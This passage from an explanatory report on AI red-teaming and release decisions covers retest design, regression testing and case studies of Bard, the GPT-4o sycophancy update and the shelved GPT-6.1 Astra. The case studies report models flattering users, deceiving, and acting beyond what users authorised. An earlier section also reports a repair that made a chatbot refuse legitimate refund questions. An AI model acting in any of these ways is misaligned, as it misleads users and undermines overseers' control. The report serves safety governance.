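| Gemma 4B, AST | 18.2% → 87.1% | 98.8% → 28.4% | −17.2 points |

The Llama result is the most worrying for a company that relies on general benchmarks. Llama's knowledge score barely changed, but the model stopped answering about a quarter of the harmless prompts. A team that checked only the harmful prompts and the benchmark would probably have approved the repair.

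Before the repairs, the models refused between 18% and 40% of the harmful prompts, even though each set was built around a request that the model had answered. So if a tester rewords a failed prompt once and gets a refusal, the model may not have been repaired at all. These were small models, and few companies use these repair methods, so the percentages don't predict how other products will behave. But the same test works for any of the remedies described above.

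The travel company could test its refund repair in the same way. In this invented example, it tries three repairs and runs each prompt once:

| Test | No repair | Filter for the recorded wording | Refuse all refund questions | Supply the current policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False promises on 3 recorded prompts | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| False promises on 60 fresh prompts | 33 | 30 | 0 | 3 |
| Refusals of 60 legitimate refund questions | 1 | 1 | 57 | 2 |

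All three repairs passed on the recorded prompts. However, the filter barely helped on fresh prompts, and testing with legitimate questions showed that refusing everything made the chatbot useless for refunds. Supplying the current policy is clearly the best of the three. It failed on three of 60 prompts, or 5%, but the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 14%, so the company should run more prompts before relying on the 5% figure.

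Fresh prompts are a fair test only if the developers haven't seen them. Someone who didn't work on the repair should write or select them, and the developers should get the results without the prompts. Once the developers have used a prompt to improve the repair, the company needs a new one for the next test.

### From one report to many test cases

Few companies can spare people to write 60 new prompts for every finding, so most will need software to write some of them. *PersonaTeaming* (2026) notes that automated red teaming commonly starts with a set of seed prompts and alters them to find more failures. Salesforce's automated tests work this way, and their seeds include both publicly known attacks and attacks that worked for its own testers.

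Human seeds are valuable because prompts written entirely by software tend to be mechanical and miss subtler approaches, according to *From Seed to Harvest* (2025). The paper's method gives the software successful human prompts and descriptions of the strategies behind them. For image generators, this combination gave more consistent and comprehensive coverage than either alone. People still need to check a sample of the variants, because a small change in wording can turn a harmful request into a harmless one.

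Similar cases can improve the fix as well as the test. Lee and Kahng simulated fixing the instructions for a model that moderates online comments. When their system revised the instructions using only the failed case, accuracy on unseen comments rose from 40.3% to 42.8%. When it also used a stated reason for the failure and a few similar cases, accuracy reached 50.2%. An event's reporting form could therefore ask participants why an answer is wrong, which takes a few seconds and gives the developers a rule to test.

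### Keeping the fault from coming back

After the retest, the company adds the recorded prompts, some variants and some legitimate questions to its regression test set. OpenAI similarly built new tests from the incidents with its long-running model. *Risk-based test framework* recommends running the set whenever the model version, prompt templates or document search changes, and after major updates to the documents. A chatbot rarely repeats an answer word for word, so the tests should check whether each answer follows the rules, for example by not promising a refund outside the policy.

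*CASPER* (2026) points out that a single failed test tells you less about a language model than about ordinary software, because the model may occasionally give a wrong answer even if nothing has changed. Suppose the travel company has 200 stored cases and the chatbot has a 2% chance of failing each one. The chance that it passes all 200 is 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 1.8%. If the company required it to pass every case, an unchanged chatbot would fail about 98 times in 100.

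It's more useful to group the cases by type of failure and compare each group with its usual result. If one of the 20 refund cases normally fails and six fail after an update, someone should investigate. *CASPER* also proposes starting with the groups that a change is most likely to affect, which helps when there isn't time to run everything. A severe failure, such as revealing a passport number, deserves investigation even if it happens only once.

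The set also needs to be kept up to date. If the travel company starts refunding cancelled hotel bookings in January, an answer that was correct in December becomes wrong, and the chatbot will fail the old test when it answers correctly. Each stored case should therefore include the rule it depends on, the date of that rule and the name of the person who will update it.

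## How findings affect the decision to release

Suppose the travel company's launch is a week away, and its repaired chatbot still makes false refund promises on three of 60 new prompts. The testers usually have no power to decide whether a 5% failure rate is acceptable. A finding can delay a release only if someone has the authority to stop it and there is time to investigate. The company also needs to state beforehand what result would be unacceptable. Otherwise, the testers will end up arguing with the people who promised the launch date.

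A useful threshold also includes how sure the company has to be. With three failures in 60 prompts, the repair just passes a rule of "no more than 5% in the test", but it fails if the company must be 95% confident that the true rate is below 5%. Under that stricter rule, 60 prompts would be enough only if none failed, and with three failures the company would need at least 153. The stricter rule gives the people who want to launch a reason to pay for more testing.

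### What stops a finding inside an organisation

*Organization Matters*, the study based on interviews with 17 people in China, describes three organisational obstacles, which it calls resistance, mediocracy and inertia.

Resistance arises largely because testing comes late. Eleven interviewees described red teaming that began after the software was built, and four described it just before public release, when any serious finding means expensive rework. One interviewee's team tested weather-prediction software and interrupted the sensors that supplied its data. Managers at first thought the team's invented disaster reports might make good publicity. Once they understood the weakness, they were furious and ordered the attacks to stop. The staff defending the system had no way to fix the weakness. Another tester said his boss hinted, on the fifth day of an exercise, that the defenders should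 win.

Mediocracy means settling for the minimum that a regulator will accept. One expert wrote prompts to test whether a government chatbot would produce any of four to five thousand sensitive terms. A chatbot can pass that test and still give dangerous advice in inoffensive words. An engineer at an online shop said the company aimed to be the "second least" compliant in AI safety, because regulators would go after the worst offender.

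Testers who knew how their colleagues had trained a model tended to look where the developers had already built defences. One manager told testers to avoid attacks documented online, assuming engineers had already fixed those vulnerabilities. A regression test set would have shown whether they had.

The interviewees were 26 years old on average, five were university researchers, and earlier interviewees had suggested some of the others who were recruited. The study therefore can't establish how common these obstacles are, but its examples show how little power some testers have. On one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers. A tester of a virtual make-up app had stronger backing because early results fell short of Apple's App Store standards, which her product director couldn't waive even in a disagreement with her team.

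### Bard and the warnings from Google's staff

The well-known case closest to an internal event is Google's request that employees test its chatbot Bard shortly before its public introduction in March 2023. Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a reprint of a Bloomberg investigation, draws on internal documents and the accounts of 18 current and former workers. One tester called Bard "a pathological liar". Another reported that, when asked how to land a plane, it regularly gave advice that would have led to a crash. In February, nearly 7,000 people viewed an internal message asking Google not to launch, many of whom agreed that Bard's answers were contradictory or badly wrong.

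Members of the group responsible for upholding Google's AI principles then submitted a risk evaluation in which they said Bard wasn't ready because it could cause harm. The group's leader, Jen Gennai, overruled the evaluation, according to people familiar with the matter. Gennai replied that the decision wasn't hers alone. She said she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a limited experimental launch with stronger guardrails and disclaimers.

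If Gennai's account is right, the warnings reached people with the authority to stop the launch, which leaves the question of what standard they applied. Google scored products' readiness in several categories and required 100% in some, such as child safety. But in December 2022, soon after ChatGPT appeared and Google's leaders declared a "code red", Gennai told her group that 80 or 85% on fairness might be enough for a launch.

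A lower standard can be sensible for a small trial, which exposes fewer people and is easy to stop. Lowering it to keep up with a competitor is harder to defend, because the competitor's launch doesn't make the product safer. However, the investigation relies heavily on accounts from unhappy employees, and some others at Google thought the checks were sufficient and Bard was safer than its rivals.

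### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that experienced model designers had tried the update in what the company calls "vibe checks". Some felt its behaviour was slightly off. The designers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style.

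The rest of the evidence looked good. The update did well on stored tests, and the few users who received it in an A/B test, which compares versions across groups of users, seemed to like it. OpenAI launched the update because of those users' reactions and later called the decision "the wrong call". The company finished the rollout on 25 April, changed the system message late on 27 April and began restoring the earlier version the next day.

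The favourable evidence was weaker than it looked. OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy, and it could learn little about sycophancy from good scores on other tests. The A/B test used measures such as users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI had also trained the update on ratings of that kind. A model trained this way will tend to get good ratings in a trial, whether or not its answers are good for people.

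The tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, while tests for invented content and deception were used more to track progress. As a result, most forms of benign misuse had no threshold that could stop the update.

Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B results overrule the vibe checks. The criticism is fair, but OpenAI doesn't report how often testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine. Suppose one update in ten has a serious fault, and testers feel uneasy about 80% of the faulty updates and 30% of the sound ones. Then only about 23% of the updates that make them uneasy would be faulty.

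Cancelling every such update would be wasteful, but a 23% chance of a serious fault easily justifies a few days' delay. In that time, someone could have asked the testers for examples and written several dozen prompts that invited flattery.

OpenAI has since committed to treating faults such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results look good and the only evidence of a fault is testers' judgement. The company doesn't say how many testers must object, or how strongly.

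### GPT-6.1 Astra and what a threshold does

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) attributes the decision to concerns researchers raised during internal testing. The decision did not result from a hackathon. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and telling users what work it had done, according to Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that OpenAI also saw what it considered high levels of deception.

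Jain also said that the model was less lazy than before. If OpenAI had judged it on an average score, that improvement could have offset the worse behaviour. A minimum standard for each property prevents this, which is the main practical effect of a binding threshold. It also means that people who want a delay don't have to win the whole argument again each time.

Jain's statements don't specify what test result would have allowed the release, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI set that threshold before seeing the results. Public pressure may also have contributed to the decision. Beaumont (2026) notes in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. Beaumont also calls the decision a delay, while most other reports describe the release as cancelled.

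An earlier decision about Astra, OpenAI's flagship GPT-6 model, had a clearer trigger. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in August, after internal evaluations, the company could not rule out that the model had "critical" cyber capabilities. OpenAI therefore expanded its testing and paused internal activities that didn't meet stricter security requirements. If it had needed proof of the danger before acting, staff could have carried on as usual while the tests continued.

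OpenAI also interrupted some of Astra's training, for a different reason. It paused certain runs for two weeks after a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, and held back some larger runs until it had set higher safety standards for the training environment. It restarted one large run on 28 August, after the new standards were in place.

Companies can still change their own thresholds. Fortune (2025) quotes the April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework, which said the company might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The reasoning resembles Google's in 2022, although outsiders can at least see a written exception in advance.

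| Case | What testers reported | Standard for release | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bard, 2023 | False and dangerous answers | Readiness scores, with less than 100% acceptable in some categories | Launched as an "experiment" |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | A feeling that something was off | No blocking test for sycophancy | Launched, then withdrawn within days |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Deception and work beyond what users had authorised | A bar for safety and alignment, with no published figure | Not released |

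Bard's testers had concrete examples of advice that could kill someone, and Google launched Bard anyway, so how specific the warnings were doesn't explain these outcomes. The three cases involve different companies, years and products, so they can't prove that a threshold made the difference. In all three, though, the people who found the problem depended on someone else's rule for acting on it.

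### Whether testing reassures more than it protects

Critics argue that a company can use red teaming to make a product look safe. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) found in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* that exercises differed widely in purpose, methods and effect on later decisions. They concluded that presenting red teaming as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater", a term for visible precautions that do little to protect anyone. *Organization Matters* takes up their proposal to define the goals of an exercise, base it on realistic threats and decide how the organisation will report and fix any problems found.

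In a 2025 report for the research institute Data & Society, Singh and colleagues ask whose interests an exercise protects and who gets to define a problem. In an internal event, the company usually decides both. Employees might spend an afternoon checking only that a chatbot never insults the brand, and the company could truthfully announce that it had red-teamed the product, even if nobody had checked whether the chatbot gives advice that loses customers money.

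Practitioners answer the charge that developers see red teaming as a complete solution by saying it is only one input among several. OpenAI describes it that way in its account of the GPT-4o update, alongside stored tests, expert checks, safety evaluations and small trials with users. The company reserves red teaming for its most advanced models and for risky new product features. The GPT-4o update went through several kinds of check, but when they disagreed, OpenAI had no rule that gave the testers' doubts enough weight.

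To avoid much of this problem, a company should hold up a release over even one confirmed serious failure until someone has dealt with it, and it shouldn't approve a release just because an event found nothing.

### Conflicts of interest and secrecy

Employees' bonuses, promotions or share options may depend on the launch of the product they are testing. Google staff responsible for safety and ethics told Bloomberg that managers had instructed them not to get in the way of new AI tools. One former employee said managers discouraged work on fairness to the point that it affected a performance review. Ethics reviews were almost entirely voluntary for most products, according to two employees, so a team in a hurry could skip them.

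Testers can have the opposite incentive, to overstate severity, if a prize or their team's budget depends on severe findings. Someone outside both the launch team and the test team should therefore rate severity. Participants also need to be able to see what happened to their reports, and to appeal to a senior person if the product team closes a serious one without fixing it.

Companies have good reason to keep some results secret, because the logs contain working attacks, but secrecy also protects them from embarrassment. *Organization Matters* points out that reputational risk discourages organisations from disclosing results. Two of its interviewees described researchers outside industry taking their findings straight to regulators, whereas companies largely tried to avoid regulators' attention.

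Secrecy can also weaken decisions within a company. Bloomberg reported that Google had separated the teams working on new AI features, which made it hard for ordinary employees to understand the work as a whole. A company could tell its staff, and preferably the public, how many findings there were by type, severity and repair status. Readers could then see, for example, that eight severe findings had not been fixed, and the company could withhold the prompts so that nobody learned how to reproduce them.

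### Whether outsiders should test first

It makes sense for employees to test most chatbots before outsiders do. The company can supervise its staff more easily, and outside specialists don't spend time on obvious faults. But an internal hackathon gives a large group of people access to an unfinished system, which can be dangerous if the system can break into computers or act for days without supervision. OpenAI's model for long tasks went beyond its limits when only a small group of staff were using it.

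Companies building frontier AI systems increasingly treat internal use as a release in its own right. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, places alignment tests and close monitoring at the internal stage and adds protection against misuse when outsiders get access. If a system has dangerous abilities, specialists, including some from outside the company, should test it in isolation before the company invites a hundred employees to attack it. Otherwise, the company accepts the risks of wide internal use before anyone independent has examined them.

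### What official guidance and law ask for

NIST's voluntary *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (July 2024) is the US guidance closest to these events. It suggests setting minimum thresholds for "go/no-go" release decisions and planning how to halt a system that poses unacceptable risks. It also suggests that people who conduct red teaming and similar exercises should not be directly involved in developing the model they test, and that organisations should analyse the results further before basing decisions on them. An internal event could follow this advice if the product's developers did not take part in the testing and someone reviewed the findings.

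The EU's AI Act legally requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to conduct and document adversarial testing. It presumes such risk when training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Employees can do some of this testing, because the documentation rules refer to both internal and external exercises. But the Act calls for standardised methods that reflect the state of the art, so a free-form hackathon would probably not qualify by itself. The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply, asks them to set criteria for acceptable risk in advance and, with some exceptions, to use independent outside evaluators.

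The EU AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Before selling these systems, developers must test them against measures and thresholds set in advance. A promptathon could suggest what to measure, but its mix of prompts would be too uneven to measure it well. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these duties, so companies need to check which date applies to them.

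California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and places the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish how they assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, how they use outside assessors, and how they review the results before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. The law lets developers set the thresholds themselves. It also protects employees who report certain serious dangers, but mainly those whose job is to assess or manage such risks, so a salesperson who found one at a hackathon might not be covered.

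OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in May, explains how the company's practices align with the California law and the EU code. It says that the company's separate Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently and doesn't depend on legal limits for computing power. A model could therefore satisfy the law and still fail the company's own standard, or the reverse.

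The travel company would probably fall outside all of these testing requirements, because it builds on another developer's model and its chatbot only answers customers' questions. It could still have to compensate customers who rely on wrong answers from the chatbot. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger who had received wrong information about bereavement fares from its chatbot.

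### What a release record should state

The people who approve a release rarely have time to read the event log. They need a record of a page or two that says what the event covered, what remains wrong and who has agreed to live with it. The travel company's record might look like this:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Scope | Test version with invented bookings and no access to payments; nobody tested it in Polish |
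| Instructions | Full briefing attached, with the definition of a failure; half of the prompts were about refunds |
| Participants | 81 employees in London and Manchester, two hours each; none had worked on the chatbot |
| Open findings | False refund promises on 3 of 60 fresh prompts after the repair; 6 of the 42 types of failure not yet repaired |
| Limits of the evidence | No customer record leaked in 1,944 answers, but a rate of up to about 0.9% remains possible |
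| Accepted risks | False refund promises, which the company will honour during a four-week trial |
| Accepted by | The head of customer service, by name and with the date |

An accepted risk should come with an estimate of its cost. If ordinary refund questions failed as often as the fresh prompts, 400 refund conversations a day would produce about 20 false promises. At £50 each, honouring them would cost £1,000 a day. The true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 14%, which would bring the cost to £2,800 a day. The person who accepts the risk should have the power to stop the trial and a budget that covers the higher figure.

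A decision to accept a risk should also expire. The travel company could end its acceptance after four weeks, after any change of model, or as soon as false promises exceed 30 a day. Otherwise, a risk that someone accepted for a small trial can remain in place when the product reaches a million people.

If a reviewer thinks the product isn't ready, the record should also include their reasons next to the decision, along with a reply from the person who overruled them. Gennai and the people who spoke to Bloomberg gave different accounts of who had set aside the warning about Bard. A signed record would have shown who made the decision and why.
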